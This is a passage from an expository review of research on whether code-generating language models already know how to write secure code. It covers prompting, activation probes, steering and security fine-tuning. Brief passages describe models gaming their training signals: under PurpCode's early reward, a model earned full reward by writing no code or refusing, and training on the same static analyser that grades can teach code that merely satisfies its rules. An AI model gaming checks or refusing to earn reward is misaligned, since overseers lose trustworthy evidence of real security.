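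The two experiments used different models and programs, so this does not show that the 70 detections were false alarms. Other researchers have seen the same tendency, though. In *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a model asked to list the weaknesses in a piece of code included two types that were not there. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreeing that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that code models are poor at identifying vulnerable code when simply asked, although probes on their activations do better.

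The mathematical proofs may also find overflows that would not happen on most modern computers. On a 64-bit machine, C would normally do the multiplication in the example with 64 bits, so $n=2^{30}+1$ would cause no overflow, and a model that found nothing wrong with the program may have been right. Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of seven selected flaws by running the code, so many of the others are probably real. Even so, the self-review result is weak evidence that the models knew about their flaws. A fairer test would show a model its flawed program and a corrected version and ask which one is safe.

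### Reminding a model about security

A general reminder to write secure code doesn't specify the flaw or how to fix it, so if the reminder makes a model's code more secure, the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

*Capability Without Security*, a July 2026 study, contains the most realistic test of reminders. Checkmarx, which sells application security software, commissioned and funded the study, and Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report carried it out. Checkmarx says The Weather Report had full control over the design and conclusions.

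Kabanov tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. His main results come from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026). An AI agent has to add a feature to a real open-source project, and each task is built around a vulnerability the project once had. The request describes only what the feature should do and gives no guidance on security.

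The models produced working code for 83–95% of the tasks, up from 44–61% for the previous generation. But only 24–36% of the solutions both worked and avoided the vulnerability in question, and Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* reports that this share had not improved. Express Computer and Lagonsin's *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (2026) give 24–36% as the share of all solutions, while Checkmarx's own summary gives it as the share of working code that was secure. The models made these mistakes even when the vulnerability had been public long before their training. Reminding the models to follow security best practices added only 1 to 8 percentage points.

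Reminders have had very different effects in other studies. The table's figures for the six commercial and six open models come from Xu and colleagues, those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from Patir and colleagues, and those for the five models on 50 prompts from Blain and Noiseux.

| Models and tasks | Measure | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models, CyberNative | Judged safe by a classifier | 21.8% | 84.3% |
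| Six open models, CWEval | Working and secure at least once in 10 attempts | 49.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | Working and secure in one attempt | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, CWEval | Working and secure in one attempt | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| Five models, 50 security-critical prompts | No flaw found by COBALT | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Kabanov's four models, SusVibes | Working and secure | 24–36% | 1–8 points more |

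The jump on CyberNative is misleading. Some of its tasks explicitly require unsafe code, such as the C function `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. Without a reminder, a model may just be following the instructions, so a low score doesn't mean it is unaware of the danger. The CWEval results are more reliable because they come from running the code. On that benchmark, a reminder noticeably improved GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's results but hardly changed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's. In Blain and Noiseux's tests, reminders made almost no difference to memory errors.

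The kind of task may explain some of the variation. Andročec (2026, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build 100 web applications each, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and once without. With the paragraph, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems for both agents. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

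Much of this improvement came from settings that a new application needs, such as security headers and cookie options. Andročec suggests that a security prompt works better when an agent is choosing the defaults for a new application than when it is changing the logic of an existing one. That would fit the small effect Kabanov found, because SusVibes tasks are changes to existing projects.

However, this paragraph was more than a reminder, since it named specific defences such as parameterised queries. It had side effects too, as the agents used about twice as many outside packages and often added login features to applications that had no users. Scanner reports are also a rough measure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a test of GitHub Copilot code in which the analyser CodeQL found the weakness in 18% of the samples, while human reviewers found it in 74%.

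### Naming the weakness

A reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. BRACE, a method from Xu and colleagues, gives this job to a second model, Google's Gemma-4-31B in their tests, which reads the task and lists the CWE weaknesses most likely to arise. BRACE removes any that are not in the official catalogue and adds the catalogue's descriptions and remedies for the rest to the prompt of the model that writes the code. Neither model needs training.

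With four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, BRACE raised the share of CyberNative programs judged safe to 91.2%, compared with 33.9% for a reminder. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on CyberNative's own examples using three methods, which averaged 58%, 64% and 68%. At face value, telling a model what to avoid worked better than training it to write secure code.

This comparison is weak evidence because a small classifier labelled the programs as safe or unsafe, and nobody tested whether they worked. When people checked 142 generated programs, they found that 60 were unsafe and that the classifier had labelled 13 of them safe. In one of the paper's examples, the BRACE version avoids an overflow partly by shortening the text the user asked the program to copy.

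The results on CWEval were more modest. With BRACE, the six open models solved 69.6% of tasks securely at least once in 10 attempts, up from 49.7%. A reminder alone raised the share to 61.9%, so naming the weakness added about 8 of the 20 points. On BaxBench, Gemma-4-31B's share of working, secure backends rose from 33.8% to 42.2%, although slightly fewer of its backends worked overall. Xu and colleagues did not compare BRACE with fine-tuned models on either benchmark.

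BRACE's prompts contain information that the original task did not, so the target model may have learned something new from them. Xu and colleagues tested this on CyberNative by changing what the target model received:

| Help given to the target model | Programs judged safe |
|---|---|
| A reminder to write secure code | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 44.2% |
| Its own review of its first draft | 54.9% |
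| Names and numbers of relevant weaknesses only | 88.0% |
| Relevant weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 91.2% |

The descriptions and remedies made little difference, which suggests that the models mostly knew how to avoid a weakness once they knew which one mattered. For example, when the task is to generate an RSA key, the name of CWE-326, "Inadequate Encryption Strength", points to the strength of the key but doesn't mention 2048 bits. If the model then writes 2048 instead of 1024, it must have learned the number in training. But some names, such as CWE-120's "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", practically contain the remedy.

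A model given only a weakness's name still learns which weakness is relevant, and smaller models often could not work that out themselves. Xu and colleagues asked six models to name three likely weaknesses for each CWEval task. Gemma-4-31B included the benchmark's official weakness in 58% of cases, while the four models that BRACE had helped on CyberNative did so in 9–33%. The test is strict, since a closely related weakness counts as wrong, but the difference is large. Small models seem to know many defences without knowing when to use them. For them, BRACE both draws on existing knowledge and supplies missing knowledge.

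### Secure code without outside information

This objection is weaker when the model does the analysis itself. In part of his study, Kabanov had the models map out possible threats before they wrote code, and the share of working, secure solutions rose from 24–36% to 43–49%. A dedicated security review of the finished code raised it to 47–56%. The instructions told the models to think about security, but the models had to identify the threats themselves. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions, so extra thinking time does not explain the gain.

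According to Express Computer, Kabanov found several cases in which a model's planning notes included the right defence but the code it then wrote was still vulnerable. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than a correct answer to a fixed-answer question, because the model produced the defence itself. However, several cases aren't enough to show how common the problem is.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini improved even more when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it could edit files and run commands. Patir and colleagues found that its share of working, secure programs on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 91.6%. It received no feedback from the attacks, and its weights did not change. Instructions built into Codex may have helped, but the model must already have had most of the knowledge these small tasks require. The gain on BaxBench was smaller, from 34.2% to 41.8%.

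Having a model criticise and rewrite its code outside such an environment was less successful. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did this, 95.8% of its working programs were secure, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. The share that both worked and were secure therefore fell slightly, to 57.1%. In one task, the model knew a more secure encryption method and switched to it, but the new method was incompatible with the decryption the task required.

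How a model works through a task may also affect the security of its code. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. GPT-5.6 Sol more often planned for the relevant security problem, implemented a defence and tested it. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5.6 Sol may also know more about security.

Kabanov's planning results and the Codex result are the best behavioural evidence that models have secure coding knowledge they don't use. In both cases, the same model wrote more code that both worked and was secure, without anyone telling it which flaw to avoid. These gains count as elicitation by the criterion of practical reach.

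These findings do not show that the models have all the necessary knowledge. Even with planning and review, about half of Kabanov's tasks ended without working, secure code. Andročec notes that in the original SusVibes study, even hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. At the end of October 2026, Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reported that insecure code was still common with newer models, although Claude and GPT-6 ranked highest.

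## What the internal activations of code models show about security

A model's answers about security often don't match the code it writes, so researchers also look for security knowledge in its activations. Some test whether a probe trained on the activations can tell secure code from insecure code. Others change the activations, or the neurons that produce them, and check whether the model then writes more secure code.

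### Reading vulnerability from activations

To train a probe, researchers run the model on programs they have already labelled as vulnerable or secure and record its activations at one layer, often at the program's last token. Each program yields a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. The usual kind of probe, logistic regression, learns a set of weights $w$, one for each number, and a constant $b$. It then estimates

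$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can do little analysis of its own. If it accurately detects vulnerabilities in new programs, the activations must contain something that tends to accompany vulnerabilities. That could be a representation of the flaw or of a function name that often appears in flawed code.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* applies this method to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. It trains a separate probe for each of nine types of weakness, using about 50 to 150 programs per type from a collection of vulnerable programs and their corrected versions. For comparison, it asks the models directly whether a program has the weakness, giving them a description and four examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

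| Model | Accuracy when asked | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 82% |

The comparison favours the probes because they learned from dozens of labelled programs rather than four. Also, the 14B model's score was low partly because 27% of its answers were unusable. Still, the probes for the two larger models did far better than chance, while the 7B model recognised only 23% of vulnerable programs when asked.

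*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) found a similar signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used pairs of Python programs that the model had written for the same task, one safe and one vulnerable according to CodeQL. For each of five weaknesses, a probe on the best layer was 71–87% accurate.

They also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes detect. They selected the 256 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, whose outputs gave the most accurate probes. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. The size of the change had almost no correlation with the probe's accuracy. Depending on the security weakness, the most influential head ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. The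 test left out the model's other 768 heads, so a looser relationship may exist across the whole model. But an accurate probe doesn't identify the parts of the model that make its code secure.

### Signs of insecurity before the code is written

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked for a signal before the model had written any code. They made small random changes to the prompts in CWEval and gave each version to three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. In a request to unpack an archive, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" was enough to make DeepSeek-Coder-33B leave out the check that keeps files inside the destination folder.

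Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was about 0.70. Probes averaged 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for insecure settings, such as weak RSA keys (0.684).

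Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that whether a model validates input is determined early, because a check changes the structure of the function, but that the key length is determined only when the model reaches that point in the code. This is plausible, but they sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand and did not test the explanation by running probes during generation.

The probes may also have learned something narrower than security. Each covered one weakness in one language for one model, using altered versions of much the same prompt, so it could have learned which alterations made the code less secure in that setting. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work did about as well, so part of the signal probably reflects whether the code works.

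### Comparing two versions of a program

Probes do much worse when one probe has to cover many kinds of flaw. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, tested eight models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters on three collections of C programs, each in a vulnerable and a corrected version. On single programs, the best AUC was only 0.648. But the same activations distinguished one type of weakness from another with a median AUC of 0.877.

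The activations were much more informative about pairs. Melo and colleagues averaged the activations for the vulnerable and secure versions separately, then subtracted the secure average from the vulnerable one to get a direction. They scored new programs by how far their activations lay along this direction. In the main analysis, the vulnerable version scored higher than the corrected version in 87–88% of pairs, and averages for different groups of models were 83–86%.

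The two results are compatible because scores vary much more between unrelated programs than between the vulnerable and corrected versions of the same program. Suppose one program scores 41 with the flaw and 39 without it, and another scores 12 with the flaw and 10 without it. The vulnerable version scores higher in both pairs, but no cut-off separates the vulnerable programs from the corrected ones. Melo and colleagues conclude that the models represent vulnerability mainly as a relation, in which one version is riskier than another, and that a linear probe on a single program misses most of it. A small nonlinear probe did no better, although a larger one might.

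This may also help explain why the earlier probes were more accurate, since a probe for a single weakness deals with less variety than one that covers every flaw in a large collection. Technical choices matter too. In Melo and colleagues' tests, the AUC changed by up to 0.117 depending on how they combined the activations of a program's tokens.

### Steering towards secure code

Steering tests whether a difference in the activations affects what the model writes. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built their steering vector by giving a model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled (A) and (B), and asking it to choose. They recorded the activations at one layer twice, once after adding the letter of the secure version and once after adding the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$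 pairs:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{secure}}-a_i^{\text{insecure}}\right)$$

Half the time, (A) was the secure version, so the effect of the letter itself should average out. Fifty pairs of Python programs were enough for a stable vector. When the model writes code, the method changes the activations $a$ at that layer for every token:

$$a\leftarrow a+\alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the vector, and a negative value pushes towards insecure code. In one example, Llama 3.1 had to write code to save an order in a database. It wrote a parameterised query when the vector was added, but put the user's input directly into the command when the vector was subtracted.

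The table shows the effect of $\alpha=1$ on 91 tasks from CodeGuard+, a benchmark that combines functional tests with static analysis. The last column averages over tasks, so it is not the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% | 45.8% → 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% | 61.5% → 61.9% |
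| Mistral 7B | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% | 57.3% → 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% | 60.0% → 65.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% | 56.3% → 61.0% |

Steering modestly increased how often every model wrote code that was both working and secure. On CWEval, four of the models improved by 1 to 3 percentage points, to 17–20%. Without steering, they had already solved 31–39% of those tasks securely at least once in 10 attempts. So even with steering, the models' usual output left out much of the secure code they could already write.

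With stronger steering ($\alpha=3$), the simple security rate of Llama 3.1 rose further, to 67.4%, but the share of its programs that both worked and were secure fell to 48.4%, slightly below the unsteered model's.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* intervenes more selectively, using a separate vector for each weakness. It adds a vector only when the probe for that weakness detects a risk, and adds less of it as the program gets longer. Without this reduction, the 7B model's score on HumanEval, a test of whether code works, fell from 79.9% to 69.6%.

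The paper compares four ways of making the vectors, including the difference between averages, the probe's own weights and the output of a small neural network. The best raised the 7B model's security rate from 76.8% to 85.7%, while the 3B and 14B models gained only about a point. The paper's headline combines this 8.9-point gain with a 2.1-point gain on HumanEval, but different methods produced them. The paper also measures security and function on separate sets of tasks, so the results don't show how many programs were both secure and working.

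Yan and Yao found that steering worked better at the heads that had affected the results when switched off than at the heads with the most accurate probes. They then added a safety vector and a correctness vector, each at the heads most important for that property. Averaged over the five weaknesses, the vulnerability rate fell by 26.9 points and correctness rose by 7.5. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, the rate fell from 64.7% to zero. These are large effects, but each weakness had only 51 to 70 test questions, and the main verdicts came from CodeQL and GPT-4.1 rather than from running the programs.

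### One vector for many repairs

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether different security fixes have anything in common inside a model. The researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair do the same task and differ in one cryptographic choice, such as whether they use a 2048-bit or 1024-bit RSA key, or the hash function SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1. Subtracting the model's activations on the insecure program from its activations on the secure one gives a vector for the repair.

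Repairing the same mistake in different languages gave fairly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61–0.69 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Repairing different mistakes in the same language gave an average of only 0.10–0.13. Lengthening a key and choosing a better hash function therefore change the model's activations in quite different ways.

Even so, the repairs had a common component. Lu and colleagues scaled all the repair vectors to the same length, because the largest were 14 to 22 times as long as the smallest, and then extracted one shared direction for each model. Of the repairs held back for testing, 89–98% pointed at least slightly in that direction. Their average cosine with it was about 0.33, so only about a tenth of a typical repair's squared length lies along the shared direction ($0.33^2\approx0.11$).

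Adding the small shared vector during generation still raised the rate of secure choices by 5.3 to 15.0 points across five models. The models do seem to have something like a general switch towards secure cryptography, but the shared vector doesn't capture most of what distinguishes one repair from another.

### Training only the neurons that matter for security

Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, change the model's weights instead of its activations, but only for a few neurons. To find them, they ask the model whether a program is secure and calculate how sensitive the error in its answer is to each neuron. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of neuron $i$, the neuron's score is the average size of the gradient over many labelled programs:

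$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}\right|\right]$$

A neuron scores high if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's judgment. Thang and colleagues fine-tune only the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, using secure programs. Neurons with similar scores share their updates, which reduces the number of trainable parameters to 1.9 million on average, compared with 9 billion in full fine-tuning.

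The table averages the results for six models. The percentages come from the individual models' scores, which don't quite match the paper's own summary row.

| Method | Trainable parameters | C++ programs judged secure | Java programs judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | none | 33% | 57% |
| GoodVibe | 1.9 million | 88% | 78% |
| LoRA | 6.2 million | 86% | 75% |
| Full fine-tuning | 9.0 billion | 85% | 86% |

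These scores have weaknesses. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters judged the programs, and a program could count as secure even if it didn't work. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GoodVibe raised the C++ score from 46% to 76%, but the Java score only from 67% to 71%. Training and test tasks both came from CyberNative, where some requests call for unsafe code. One prompt asks for a string long enough to overflow its destination, and the paper counts the trained model's added size check as an improvement.

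Thang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons matters. Training the most active neurons instead of the most sensitive ones gave a C++ score of only 50%. Training randomly chosen neurons gave a C++ score 24% lower than GoodVibe's selection, which is 64% if the drop is absolute and 67% if it is relative. Either way, random neurons still produced more than half of the improvement over the untrained models. The gradient method selects better neurons to train, but the random-neuron result doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that security reasoning is confined to a small set of neurons.

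### Whether the ability was already there

Steering and GoodVibe support an argument for elicitation, which has two premises and a conclusion:

- Adding a fixed vector, or changing a few neurons, makes a model write more secure code.
- The vector or the changed neurons do not themselves contain the secure code.
- The rest of the model must therefore have supplied it, so the model could already write it.

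This argument is stronger than the general one, which relies on only a few parameters changing, because steering changes none. When Llama 3.1 writes a parameterised query under steering, its existing weights must already have been able to produce the syntax. But each premise is open to objections.

The improvement in the first premise might not be real, because a vector could favour code that merely looks safe, such as idioms that a static analyser accepts. The CWEval results partly address this, since those programs had to pass security tests. There is some sign of a broader effect, though. When Wendlinger and colleagues applied their vector at triple strength to a question about planning an event, the model's advice put more emphasis on safety and regulatory compliance.

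Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether any equally large change to the activations would have the same effect. Llama 3.1 wrote working, secure code 49.0% of the time with random vectors, 49.7% without steering and 52.9% with the security vector, so the direction matters. However, Llama 3.1 is the model whose working programs became hardly any more secure, and most of its gain came from writing more programs that worked. The same control on DeepSeek-Coder or CodeLlama would be better evidence about security.

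Reversing a vector is another useful control, because subtracting a direction that really represents security should make code less secure. In the same study, the share of working, secure programs fell for four of the six models and stayed about the same for Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. The linear-corrections results are more troubling because two of the four reversed corrections raised the 7B model's security rate, from 76.8% with no correction to 78.9% and 80.4%. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* suggests that the vectors for different weaknesses partly cancelled out when added together, which could explain a lack of change but not an improvement in security.

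The direction may also follow something that accompanies security rather than security itself. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it, partly because individual tokens in insecure code point away from the security vector. Their example is a password function that uses MD5, a broken hash function, so the vector may just be responding to the name. Names are less likely to explain Melo and colleagues' results, because a direction learned from one family of weaknesses correctly ordered about 84% of pairs from other families. Program length probably doesn't explain those results either. Correcting for it barely changed the AUC on single programs, though Melo and colleagues don't give the corrected figure for pairs.

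They acknowledge that the direction could represent edited code in general, because every pair consists of code before and after a patch. Testing this would require similar pairs from ordinary clean-up work, and the only such collection they found, for C++, has just 16 examples. The cryptography pairs are less prone to this problem because both programs have the same structure and differ only in the one choice.

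The second premise fails if the intervention adds new information. Its small size doesn't rule this out. At 16 bits per number, a steering vector for Llama 3.1 takes up 8 kilobytes and GoodVibe's changes take up nearly 4 megabytes, and either is enough to hold a rule about key lengths. Lu and colleagues have the best answer to this objection. Their shared vector still helped when they fitted it without any examples of the mistake they were testing. If the fitting data contained no examples of key lengths, the information that 2048 bits is more secure than 1024 can't have come from such examples, so the model must already have known it.

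GoodVibe has no comparable control, since it trains on secure programs of the same kind as the test tasks. But Thang and colleagues also tested the models without this training, instructing them to write code "in a secure manner". This instruction raised the Java score from 57% to 75%, close to GoodVibe's 78%, so most of the Java gain probably comes from eliciting what the models already knew. In C++, it raised the score only from 33% to 52%, far below GoodVibe's 88%. The remaining gap could reflect new knowledge, a weak prompt or a greater willingness to depart from unsafe requests.

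Even convincing evidence that a model already had the knowledge doesn't show where it came from. Most of the models in these studies had been through instruction tuning, which may have taught them something about security. StarCoder2 had not, but Melo and colleagues found the same pattern in it as in the tuned models, which suggests that pretraining is enough to produce the signal. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this more directly by running the same probes on one model before and after its post-training.

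## What security fine-tuning changes in a code model

Researchers can find out what security fine-tuning adds by running the same tests on a code model before and after it. The interpretation of the results depends partly on who wrote the training examples. Secure programs from other sources may teach the model something new, while programs it wrote itself are more likely to reinforce what it could already do.

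### Learning from other people's fixes

SafeCoder, the method behind the RSA example, dates from 2024 and is still a common baseline. Its training set includes 1,268 pairs of programs, 803 of them from an earlier dataset. Jingxuan He and colleagues drew the other 465 from 145 million changes to public GitHub projects. They first selected small changes whose descriptions contained security keywords, which left about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on the code before and after each change and kept the change only if it removed every instance of a weakness. After some clean-up, this left the 465 pairs, which cover 23 types of weakness in six languages. For each of these pairs, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that described what both programs do without mentioning security.

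The training concentrates on the tokens that differ between the two programs. A mask $m_t$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. For the secure program $o^{\text{sec}}$, written in response to instruction $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}}=-\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}}\log P(o_t^{\text{sec}}\mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}},i)$$

Reducing this loss makes the secure tokens more likely. A second term, called an unlikelihood loss, makes the tokens of the vulnerable program less likely:

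$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}}=-\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}}\log\left(1-P(o_t^{\text{vul}}\mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}},i)\right)$$

The two functions in the RSA pair differ only in key length. If 2048 and 1024 are single tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 at that point, the loss on 2048 is $-\log 0.3\approx1.20$ and the loss on 1024 is $-\log(1-0.6)\approx0.92$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.03, the losses fall to about 0.05 and 0.03. The rest of the function contributes nothing to either loss.

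These formulas don't show whether the training elicits a capability or creates one. If the model had initially assigned 2048 a probability of one in a million, the first loss would have been about 13.8, and training would have pushed the model strongly towards a number it almost never wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model would have had to write 2048 itself before training could reinforce it.

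SVEN, which He and Vechev introduced in 2023, used similar security losses but applied them to a model that had already finished its other training. SVEN also penalised changes to the model's next-token probabilities to preserve its general ability. He and colleagues found that settings that made the code more secure also made it work less often. SafeCoder drops the penalty and instead mixes the security pairs with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary instruction-tuning examples.

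He and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 60 coding scenarios, sampling 100 programs for each and checking their security with CodeQL. The pretrained models wrote secure code 56–67% of the time. Ordinary instruction tuning brought this to 59–70%, and tuning with SafeCoder brought it to 89–93%. HumanEval scores after SafeCoder tuning were only 1 to 3 points lower than after ordinary tuning. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 92.1% of the time with the full SafeCoder method. Removing only the masks lowered this to 79.9%, and removing only the unlikelihood loss lowered it to 87.0%.

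The pretrained models already wrote secure code more than half the time, so much of the gain probably came from eliciting knowledge they already had. But the average doesn't show how their successes were spread across scenarios. A model that writes secure code in half its attempts at every scenario has the same average as one that always succeeds in half the scenarios and never in the others. SafeCoder would make the first model more consistent, but it might have to teach the second something new for the scenarios it always fails.

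The 90% figure is also weak evidence that the programs worked. He and colleagues discarded programs that could not be parsed or compiled, and CodeQL checked the rest for a single weakness per scenario. HumanEval tested whether code worked, but on different tasks.

### Learning from the model's own programs

Real security fixes are scarce, as the 465 pairs from 145 million changes show, so Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) generated their own examples for *PROSEC*. They used one language model to write requests that tend to lead to a given weakness, such as asking for a web page that displays what the user typed. The model they wanted to train wrote the programs. When a static analyser found a flaw, they told the model what was wrong and asked it to fix the code. Preference training then made the fixed version more likely than the flawed one.

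The model wrote both versions itself and needed outside help only to identify the flaw. ProSec therefore mainly trains a model to write secure code without the hint it previously needed. The training lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini, again according to a static analyser.

Phi-3-mini without the security fine-tuning did about as well when it received the analyser's findings and could revise its code several times. On a smaller set of tasks, 26.3% of its programs were still vulnerable after up to five revisions and 19.4% after up to ten, compared with 25.0% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model use by default an ability it already had, at least for flaws the analyser can detect.

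ProSec also needs examples in which ordinary code is the better answer. Without them, the model might add security measures even where they cause errors. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of these examples, the share of vulnerable programs fell to about 6%, but the model's score on ordinary coding tasks fell from 42.8% to about 15%.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for each program instead of on pairs of programs. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) prepared their model for this stage by first having it answer requests with the relevant security rules in the prompt. When asked to load a YAML file, for example, the model should recall that unchecked input is dangerous and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. They kept the answers that passed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on them without the specific rules in the prompt. The model usually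 wrote these answers itself, but the rules came with explanations and code examples from online documentation, so this fine-tuning could have added knowledge.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a static analyser checked the model's Python programs. At first, the model could earn full reward by writing no code. Liu and colleagues changed the rewards to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusing still earns more in difficult cases. A model with a 60% chance of writing secure code earns 0.6 on average by trying and 0.8 by refusing. Other training tasks reward working code and penalise unnecessary refusals, which should limit this incentive to refuse.

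SecCoderX, the method of Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, uses a second language model to judge security. This reward model learned from labelled examples of vulnerable and secure code. Because unit tests for thousands of invented tasks would be expensive, SecCoderX compares each program with the one the model wrote before training. The total reward is

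$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 for code judged secure and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{len}}$ ranges from 1 for a similar length to −2 for a very different one, and $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted program that is judged secure, similar in length and 80% similar in structure scores $1+2+1+2(1.8)=7.6$. A correctly formatted but vulnerable program of similar length scores 2. An empty program that is judged secure scores $1+2-2-4=-3$, so SecCoderX discourages empty answers much more strongly than PurpCode does.

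Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already knew how to write secure code and that a suitable reward was enough to bring this knowledge out. This is plausible, since the models wrote all the programs that earned rewards. But the string-rewriting experiments showed that rewards can also lead a model to strategies it had practically never used, so success with a reward does not prove that the models already had the knowledge. The reward model is also imprecise, since only about 59% of the programs it flagged on the test sets were vulnerable.

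### Why the gains shrink when the programs run

Wu and colleagues retested SafeCoder and ProSec on CyberSecEval, which checks code for known insecure patterns, and CWEval, which runs the code. The last column shows the security verdict multiplied by the share of functional tests the program passed, so a partly working program earns partial credit.

| Model | Security training | Judged safe, CyberSecEval | Functional tests passed, CWEval | Secure and working, CWEval |
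|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None | 64.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 79.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| | ProSec | 77.0% | 27.4% | 13.6% |
| | SecCoderX | 73.6% | 44.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 61.5% | 60.2% | 32.9% |
| | SafeCoder | 67.9% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| | ProSec | 69.3% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| | SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.1% | 34.3% |

All three methods improved the static result for both models, but only SecCoderX improved either model's result on CWEval, and then by little more than a point. Wu and colleagues developed SecCoderX, so they had an interest in showing the older methods' weaknesses. However, *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The model's score on CodeLMSec, another security benchmark that does not test function, rose from 75.9% to 87.2%. On CWEval,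 the share of C and C++ programs that both worked and were secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2%, and the share for Python fell slightly.

Combined scores fell partly because the trained models write fewer working programs. This explains only part of the drop for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder, since its functional score fell by about a third and its combined score by half.

The same kind of tool often selects the training data and grades the results. SafeCoder used CodeQL both to verify its training pairs and to evaluate the model's programs, and ProSec used one static analyser for both purposes. A model trained this way can learn to write code that satisfies the analyser's rules, even if the code would not resist an attack.

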